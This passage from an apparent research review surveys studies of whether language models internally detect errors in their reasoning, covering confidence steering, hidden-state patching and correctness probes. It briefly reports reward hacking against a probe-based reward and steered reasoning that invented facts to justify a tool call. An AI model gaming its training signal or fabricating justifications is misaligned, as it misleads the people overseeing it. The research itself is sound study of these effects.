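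After each proposal, the researchers inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probability of each digit. They computed a difference-of-means direction between high and low ratings, then removed the inserted words and added or subtracted this direction at the proposals.

Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar by 36 to 42 percentage points. Steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. This confidence direction was derived from confidence ratings alone, but it worked about as well as a stopping direction derived from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. The stopping direction hardly changed the confidence ratings.

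When the researchers steered the model continuously from a mid-chain proposal onward, steering toward high confidence shortened the rest of the chain by about 1,300 tokens, and steering toward low confidence lengthened it by about 2,500. Accuracy changed little in either case, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

These results show that confidence can influence whether a model keeps checking, but not that it usually determines whether it does. Without steering, the ratings were only weakly related to whether the model stopped, with a rank correlation of 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a chain. Because final proposals are rare, the correlation would have been below 0.6 even if the relationship had been perfect. Cheng and colleagues also steered confidence, which is different from a signal that a particular answer is wrong.

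The checks a model writes in its reasoning can also affect its answer. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* examines two gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Correcting mistaken checks, or corrupting correct ones, changed the accuracy of the final solution.

The study also traced checking to a small number of "experts". These are alternative MLPs, and the network uses only a few of them for each token. Combining the outputs of these experts could make the models start checking. This is evidence that checking has an internal cause, but the experts might start a check whether or not the model has made a mistake.

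### Does a failed chain contain the solution?

A model that fails a problem might still hold information that would have led to the right answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested this on the 1,319 school word problems in GSM8K's test set. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of them when it could write out its reasoning and 8.7 per cent when told to give only the answer.

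The researchers copied the hidden state at one token of the written reasoning into the same layer of the answer-only run, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers. For 99.5 per cent of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. These problems include all but six of the 211 that Llama had got wrong with written reasoning. In the blending experiment, a hidden state from another run made the output incoherent, but these results show that this does not have to happen.

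The 99.5 per cent recovery rate is less impressive because a problem counts as recovered if even one patch works. A chain of 150 tokens, with 16 layers to patch, allows 2,400 attempts. In Llama's failed chains, the median share of successful patches was 8.1 per cent, which would be roughly 190 of those attempts.

As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 patches that had worked and replaced each with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7 per cent of the random vectors still produced the right answer, so the content of the hidden state matters. But that rate is high when each problem allows hundreds of attempts, and the control did not measure how many problems random vectors would recover if they had as many attempts as the real patches.

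The successful patches may also have worked by making the model solve the problem again. Patches often made Llama ignore the instruction and write out a full solution, which was right 62.5 per cent of the time. When it gave a bare answer, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time, barely more than without a patch. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6 against 22.0 per cent). If the hidden states mainly carried the finished solution, late patches should work better, because most of the calculation comes later.

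A fresh attempt can succeed without any stored solution. A model that solves a problem 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Sampling many new solutions to the 211 failed problems would show how much of the recovery comes from extra attempts. Until someone does this, Mehrafarin and colleagues have good evidence that hidden states from a failed chain can trigger correct reasoning, but weaker evidence that those states already contained the solution.

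### Steering a decision before the reasoning begins

The error signal in the first step could merely reflect difficulty, but early information can also have a strong effect. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a reasoning model decides whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, before it starts to reason. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, linear probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning.

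The researchers then steered the models using the difference between the mean activations for "tool" and "no tool" at that point. At the highest strengths, this reversed 11 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether the steering was towards or away from using a tool. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

The reasoning often changed to support the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3 to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally declined. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. On one of the two tests, two language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3 call a tool, and in 53 of these the reasoning included invented facts or intentions that supported the call.

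The steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the state before the first token alone determined the decision. Steering only during the prompt would test that. A preference for using a tool is also not an error signal. Still, the result shows that an internal state can shape a whole chain of reasoning that never mentions it.

### Does doubt need words to have an effect?

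*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* argues that doubt has no effect until the model puts it into words. A language model chooses each token based on the tokens so far, not its past internal states. The paper therefore calls unwritten doubt "informationally inert", and says that a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" makes the doubt available to later steps.

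However, attention heads read hidden states at earlier positions, so what layer 20 computes at one token can reach layer 21 at every later token. This is how the confidence Gemma stores just after an answer reaches the rating it gives later.

Hidden states are calculated entirely from the text, so they add no information to it, but they can still affect what the model writes. If the weights are fixed and the doubt $Z$ is a function of the text $s$, it carries no further information about the answer $Y$, or in symbols $I(Y; Z \mid s) = 0$. The same is true of the 13 that a model computes after reading "5 + 8 =", and the 13 determines what it writes next. A defender of the argument therefore can't rely on the fact that hidden states add no information to the text. Doing so would also contradict the paper, which says that $I(Y; Z \mid s)$ can be greater than zero and that the extra information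 is trapped inside the model.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. An unwritten doubt that forms in a late layer can't reach the early layers, just as the correct sum was computed too late for the consistency heads to use. Writing the doubt down may therefore make it much easier for the model to use, especially if training has taught the model to follow "Wait" with a check.

The paper also offers a proof that occasional expressions of doubt are enough to bring the model back to the right answer. It assumes that whenever uncertainty is above some level $\eta$, the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least $\rho$ per step, and that each expression reduces the uncertainty by at least $\delta$. If the uncertainty starts at $H_0$, the expected number of steps until it falls to $\eta$ is then at most

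$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

If uncertainty starts at 2 bits, the target is 0.1 bits, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of a doubt that reduces uncertainty by 0.1 bits, the limit is 380 steps. The proof assumes most of its conclusion by assuming that doubt always helps. It also concerns certainty, not correctness, so a model that is completely sure the shop sold 63 pencils has an uncertainty of zero even if that answer is wrong.

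The experiments are more informative than the proof. The researchers took wrong solutions from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points and inserted a short phrase expressing doubt. About 15 per cent of the solutions then reached the right answer. When the cut came 90 per cent of the way through, almost none did so without the phrase.

This shows that written doubt can lead to a correction, but not that it conveys the model's own doubt. The researchers inserted the same phrases whatever the model's internal state was, so the phrases carried no information about it. They probably worked as an instruction to check. The experiment also included only wrong solutions, and the same phrases might make some correct ones wrong. Of the doubts that reasoning models raised without a visible error, only 16 to 37 per cent, depending on the model, came in a chain that had gone wrong.

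Blocking nine words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", lowered the accuracy of two distilled reasoning models by around 10 per cent. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024 fell from 80 to 43 per cent, or from 24 problems to 13. The fine-tuning probably suppressed the models' checks of their work as well as the words that introduce them, so the drop does not show that the words carry an internal error signal.

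### Training models to act on their doubts

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* did not train a model with the probe's signal, but suggests that doing so might close the gap between detecting errors and fixing them. *Features as Rewards* (2026) takes a related approach to invented facts, using probes to predict what reward a model should receive for correcting or retracting them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) still lists using probe signals to train models to correct their own reasoning as future work. It calls for independently verified answers and tests for reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on the probe without getting better at the task.

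A simpler method is to train a model to state its confidence. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each problem in a set of school word problems. They used the percentage of right answers as the confidence label, so seven right answers gave a label of 70. They then fine-tuned two small models to state this number after their answers. The training loss covered only the confidence rating, so training did not directly reward changes in the reasoning.

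The reasoning changed anyway, presumably because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the rating. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B checked its work in fewer than 1.5 per cent of its answers. After training, it did so in 20 per cent, mostly where its stated confidence was low. On GSM8K, the AUROC of its ratings rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and its accuracy rose from 68.7 to 71.3 per cent. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower when the model was trained on random confidence labels instead of the real ones, so most of the gain depended on the labels being informative. Accuracy rose much more on MATH-500, from 41.2 to 56.6 per cent, but random labels were tested only on GSM8K.

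All ten solutions to a question share one label, so the training rewards the model for recognising hard questions, not for telling right answers to the same question from wrong ones. In line with this, the ratings were about equally well calibrated whether the model gave them before or after its reasoning. Jang and colleagues seem to have linked the model's checking to how hard it expects a question to be, which is useful but does not require the model to detect an error.

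*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trains models to judge whether individual answers are correct. Three Qwen2.5 models generated solutions to mathematics problems and were rewarded for judging them correctly. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions so that a model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict. For comparison, they trained other copies in the usual way, by rewarding them for solving the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and average solution length.

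| Model | Trained to solve | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
| 3B | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
| 7B | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

Training models to judge solutions improved their own solutions about as much as training them to solve problems did, and the solutions were shorter. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 7B model its best average, 40.3 per cent. Training to solve problems improved judgement less reliably. When the models judged another model's solutions, this training left the 1.5B model's judging accuracy almost unchanged, lowered the 3B model's by 4.6 points and raised the 7B model's by 4.4.

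The researchers also tested whether better judgement led to corrections. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than both the original model and the one trained to solve problems. No outside program located the mistakes for it or made it try again, so the training had improved the model's ability to recover from errors by itself.

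But the inserted errors came from GPT-4.1, and Wu and colleagues found that models can learn to recognise inserted errors while missing natural ones. Judging solutions also gives a model practice in mathematics, which could help it work around an error without noticing it. A stronger test would use the model's own errors and measure the internal error signal before and after training. If removing the signal then led to fewer corrections, that would show the model uses it.

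## Do correctness probes detect correctness or something easier?

Researchers train correctness probes on answers labelled right or wrong, but a probe can use any property that tends to accompany right answers. The model may accept its right answers more often when asked about them, write them out more fully, or give them mainly to easy questions. Several studies from 2026 tested for this by measuring how well such a property alone predicts correctness, or by holding it constant. In these tests, many probes lost most of their advantage.

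### When the truth and the model's verdict conflict

A probe that reads only the model's self-judgement can look like a correctness probe until someone tests it on answers that the model misjudges. To find such cases, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film role. It then replied "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it believed its answer was correct. Crossing truth with verdict gives four groups:

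| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, before the model has read the request for a verdict. Let $\mu_A$ be the average hidden state in group A, and so on. The difference between clear successes and clear failures is $W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$. This direction mixes two properties, because the answers in A are both right and accepted, while those in D are neither. Lu separates them:

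$$W_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\bigr], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\bigr]$$

Each subtraction in $W_{\text{judge}}$ compares accepted with rejected answers of the same correctness. Each subtraction in $W_{\text{correct}}$ compares right with wrong answers that received the same verdict. The two directions add up to $W_{\text{mix}}$, and $\mu_C - \mu_B$ equals $W_{\text{judge}} - W_{\text{correct}}$. Along the mixed direction, the average score of group C therefore exceeds that of group B by

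$$W_{\text{mix}} \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_B) = \|W_{\text{judge}}\|^2 - \|W_{\text{correct}}\|^2$$

If hidden states differ more by the model's verdict than by actual correctness, the mixed direction ranks wrong answers that the model accepts above right answers that it rejects. For example, suppose the average hidden states are (2, 1) for A, (−2, 1) for B, (2, −1) for C and (−2, −1) for D. Then $W_{\text{judge}}$ is (4, 0), $W_{\text{correct}}$ is (0, 2) and $W_{\text{mix}}$ is (4, 2). Group A scores 10 and group D scores −10, so the direction looks like an excellent correctness probe on those two groups. But the wrong answers that the model accepts (C) score 6, while the right answers that it rejects (B) score −6.

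Lu also built a correctness probe from the truth labels alone, by subtracting the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The table shows how the three directions ranked the conflict cases, groups B and C. Each cell gives two AUROCs, the first for a direction computed on mathematics and tested on films, and the second for one computed on films and tested on mathematics.

| Model | Plain correctness probe ranks C above B | $W_{\text{judge}}$ ranks C above B | $W_{\text{correct}}$ ranks B above C |
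|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.30 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.82 / 0.57 | 0.22 / 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.44 |

In all eight tests, the plain correctness probe matched the model's verdict more often than the truth. Even $W_{\text{correct}}$, which Lu designed to exclude the verdict, tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones in the conflict cases, and did so again in 16 further tests on two multiple-choice datasets. Within a single subject, $W_{\text{correct}}$ beat chance only for Llama on mathematics (AUROC 0.69). Answer length and token probabilities did not explain the pattern between mathematics and films, and random directions did not reproduce it.

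Despite the reversal, these directions carry some information about correctness. When Lu compared answers to the same question and controlled statistically for the verdict, right answers still scored higher along $W_{\text{correct}}$ in every transfer between mathematics and films, but the effect of the verdict was two to four times as large.

### What the conflict cases leave open

Lu's conflict cases come from a narrow selection. The models gave eight answers to each question, and Lu kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, then picked one of each. Lu kept a pair only if the model judged both answers confidently, giving "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This left 2,307 of 5,549 mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 362 for OLMo. Conflicts made up 41 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's remaining answers in mathematics, but because of the selection, this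 figure does not show how common they are in ordinary use.

When verdicts conflict with correctness less often, a probe that reads only the verdict can appear to work well. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct and accepted (A), 50 are correct but rejected (B), 100 are incorrect but accepted (C), and 250 are incorrect and rejected (D). Scoring every accepted answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 gives an AUROC of 0.82 for correctness, although it ranks every incorrect answer in C above every correct answer in B.

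Selecting conflicts also puts some good probes at a disadvantage. Suppose the model has an imperfect estimate of whether its answer is right and bases its verdict only on that estimate. The estimate is then wrong in every conflict, so a probe that reads the estimate perfectly will rank every C above every B. Lu's test therefore can't distinguish self-approval from an imperfect estimate of correctness on which the verdict depends. It does count against the stronger claim that these probes detect errors in answers the model judges correct.

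The verdicts may partly reflect a general bias towards answering "Yes" or "No". Qwen2.5-14B rejected more than half of its right answers in mathematics (1,314 of 2,370). A bias towards "No" would put many right answers in group B even if the model rated them above its wrong ones. Lu's directions are also just differences between averages. The study did not test nonlinear probes or probes adapted to each task, which might better separate an answer's correctness from the model's verdict on it.

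### Reading the visible answer instead

Wrong answers often look different from right ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested small models on writing the conclusion that follows from a list of premises, with two other language models grading the results. For the model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier using only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a probe of the hidden states. Combining the two brought no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a classifier can recognise without checking the logic.

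The labels can create a misleading signal. Counting expected keywords is a quick way to grade a conclusion, but the count depends partly on the answer's length and wording, so any hidden state that reflects either will help predict it. With keyword labels, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.856 in a transfer test, and the ten text features reached 0.870. Careful grading reduced the share of answers marked correct from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent and changed which predictors worked best.

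Limits on answer length cause a similar problem. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that 60.6 per cent of one model's solutions to school word problems were marked correct when each was limited to 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct. Under the shorter limit, a probe could score well by predicting which solutions would be cut off.

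The meaning of a probe's result also depends on where the researcher cuts the text. Kirin's earlier tests used everything before the final-answer line, and the result was described as a prediction. A later audit of 1,557 answers to logic questions found that in 56 per cent of them the correct conclusion already appeared before that line. A probe of those answers could be detecting a conclusion that the model had already written.

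In long reasoning chains, simple text features also account for much of a probe's performance. Subhnil and colleagues gave a classifier eleven such features, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how many sentences there are. The classifier's AUROC was 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, while the probe's was 0.81 for both. The researchers had decided in advance that a lead below 0.05 would not count as evidence that the probe used information beyond the text features. The probe's lead was smaller than that, although it was statistically clear and adding the probe's score improved the text classifier.

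### When a probe does better than the answer

Villuri and colleagues also designed a task in which the form of the answer offers no clue to correctness. The model reads a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, then replies only YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid, and the others differ from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B replied YES every time, so its replies contained no information about validity. A linear probe still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on proof structures it was not trained on. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave 0.759, and a separate text-encoding model gave 0.642.

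Part of this signal came from the plausibility of the conclusion alone, since probes still reached an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises. The clearest evidence that the model used the premises comes from false conclusions that keep the same words but swap the roles of two things. For these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

Most of the information had also reached the model's output. The logit of YES minus the logit of NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The model answered YES to all of them because this difference was always positive. Moving the cutoff from zero to a value fitted on other proof structures raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In the 8B model, the logit difference reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989. If a study compares a probe only with the model's yes-or-no answers, a badly placed cutoff can therefore look like hidden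 knowledge.

In the 4B model, the probe did find information beyond the model's own verdict. It was right on 63 per cent of the 82 conclusions that the model judged wrongly, and moving the cutoff did not improve the model's accuracy. As in Lu's cases, the truth and the model's verdict conflict here, but this probe did better than chance. That may be because the researchers trained it on the same task, with exact labels, whereas Lu's main tests applied a direction learned on one subject to another.

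A second task showed that the method does not always find a signal. The model had to judge whether an ant that followed a series of moves on a grid would end at a given position. The probe reached only 0.58 and the logit difference 0.54 on long paths, compared with 0.70 and 0.59 on short paths, which the model could partly follow.

### How much of the signal is difficulty?

A probe can also predict errors by recognising hard questions. In the experiment with written conclusions, Villuri and colleagues found that four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new problems better than any probe applied before the answer. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains how an AUROC can hide this effect. Some pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from the same question and others from different questions, so the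 overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. A score that depends only on the question is the same for both answers in each of those pairs, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. It can still have a high overall AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. If a study uses only one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero, and even a high AUROC does not measure differences between attempts at the same question.

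Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by the success rate of the other solutions to the same problem, though most problems had only one other solution. This score uses neither the text nor the hidden states of the solution it rates, yet its AUROC was 0.873, as high as that of many published probes.

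Bulut then rebuilt Joey David's 2025 probe, which predicts success from the first few tokens of reasoning. On a sample of solutions to 128 problems, the rebuilt probe had an AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Among solutions to the same problem, its AUROC fell to 0.496, no better than chance. Only 22 problems had enough right and wrong solutions for this second comparison, but they contain 94 per cent of all the failures.

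Bulut did find some information about individual attempts. A probe trained specifically on differences between attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. But the strongest signals came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of these, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the model may have skipped the reasoning in those attempts.

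Bulut expects the strong results of Zhang and colleagues to shrink considerably under the same test. This is only a prediction, and answers inside a long chain may carry more information than the chain's first tokens. The comparison within problems in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* supports the prediction, since it found a much smaller difference between right and wrong solutions.

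### Two answers to the same question

Kirin used both a difficulty baseline and a comparison within questions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and applies the same 48 layers four times to every token. It was given facts and rules and had to decide whether statements were true, false or unknown. The probe read hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

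In the first comparison, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. This comparison didn't account for how difficult the questions were. For 1,164 new questions with longer proofs, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps.

| Information used | AUROC on the new questions |
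|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states added about 0.05 to the baseline, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. The baseline was hard to beat because its six facts included the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

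The comparison within questions gave the probe more support. Kirin formed 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 per cent of pairs, compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this gap, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

However, a classifier that only counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens of reasoning did just as well, at 75 per cent, so much of the information was visible in the text. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe chose correctly 76 per cent of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, but only 52 per cent otherwise. The probe may mostly detect early signs that the model will conclude prematurely. These signs help predict mistakes, but detecting them does not involve checking any step.

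The result may also be limited to this task and model. The probe's accuracy was consistent with chance both on school word problems (53 per cent of 253 pairs) and in a related model on the logic task (57 per cent of 102 pairs).

### Features of the prompt

A prompt's topic or date can also indicate that the model is likely to fail. If a question mentions a date past the model's training cutoff, a probe could predict from the date alone that the answer will be wrong. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 factual questions to separate these effects. The set includes obscure facts from before the cutoff, which models often get wrong even though the date doesn't indicate a likely error.

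The probes read the hidden state just before the model writes its first token. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that had no access to the hidden states. The classifiers used the question's words, simple measurements of its text, its subject area and, in one case, a label for its expected difficulty.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers over all questions, a difference that held up when Kazei repeated the comparison on balanced samples. On the obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate, though that difference could be chance. The hidden state was more informative about the model's behaviour. A probe that predicted whether the model would refuse a question or give a wrong answer beat the best classifier by 7.4 points.

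On two trivia datasets, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prompt classifier by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the probe's lead was only 5.8 points on the first dataset for the larger Qwen3-4B. Refusals explain little of it, because most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded them.

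Llama's probe also worked on datasets it was not trained on, where it kept about 81 per cent of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. Probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse on average than such guessing on other datasets. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may explain the difference, because it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tends to answer wrongly.

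Even Llama's result isn't evidence that the model checks its answers, because the probe reads the hidden state before Llama generates an answer. That state depends only on the prompt. So does the answer, because Llama always generated the most probable next token. The probe probably detects whether Llama has learned about the subject, which is hard to tell from the wording of a question.

### What a convincing study needs

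These results suggest five controls for any claim that a probe detects correctness:

1. The study compares the probe with classifiers that see only the question or only the text written so far. At least one of them should be a capable language model, because word counts miss much of what a text reveals. If the model gives a yes-or-no verdict, the study also needs the logits behind it.
2. It compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and checks whether they differ in length or in how soon they reach a conclusion.
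3. It reports separate results for right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts.
4. It tests the probe on a new kind of task without retraining. Good transfer is not enough by itself, since the direction that transferred best in Lu's study was the one for self-judgement.
5. It changes the signal inside the model and measures the effect on behaviour as well as accuracy, with random directions of the same size for comparison.

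Probes can read both refusal and correctness, but Kazei's steering experiments show that intervening on the two signals has different effects. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly, 97 per cent of the new replies began like a refusal. Only 30 per cent ended as one, about the same as when Kazei started the reply with refusal words instead. Steering either way along the correctness direction had similar effects and mainly changed a few borderline answers. Kazei points out that this contrast is partly built into the comparison, because a model can always begin a refusal but can give a right answer only if it has learned the fact. Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction and found no consistent improvement in accuracy, but none of the directions came from the early-reasoning probe.

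The next table shows how some of the main probes have done on these controls.

| Probe | Passed | Failed, missing or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, answers in long chains | Transfer between mathematics datasets | Weak transfer to logic; no question baseline or comparison within questions |
| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Comparison within questions, with a smaller effect | No question baseline; no consistent gain from steering |
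| Subhnil and colleagues, whole chains | Small lead over text features | Lead below the margin set in advance |
| David's early probe, rebuilt by Bulut | None | At chance within questions |
| Lu, plain correctness probe | None | Follows the verdict in conflict cases |
| Villuri and colleagues, written conclusions | None | Text features do better |
| Villuri and colleagues, yes-or-no verdicts | Text baselines; new proof structures; better than chance on the 4B model's errors | Small lead over output logits in larger models; no intervention |
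| Kirin, early reasoning | Comparison within questions on logic | Gain over question features unresolved; text classifier does as well; no steering with this probe |
| Kazei, Llama 3.2 3B | Prompt baselines; transfer between trivia datasets | Only one answer per question |

No probe in the table has passed all five controls, and none has been tested with conflict cases and an intervention together. That combination would be especially informative because it could show that self-judgement is a poor explanation for a probe's signal. It would show this if the signal indicated that an answer was wrong while the model still accepted it, and strengthening the signal made the model reject that answer but not its correct ones.
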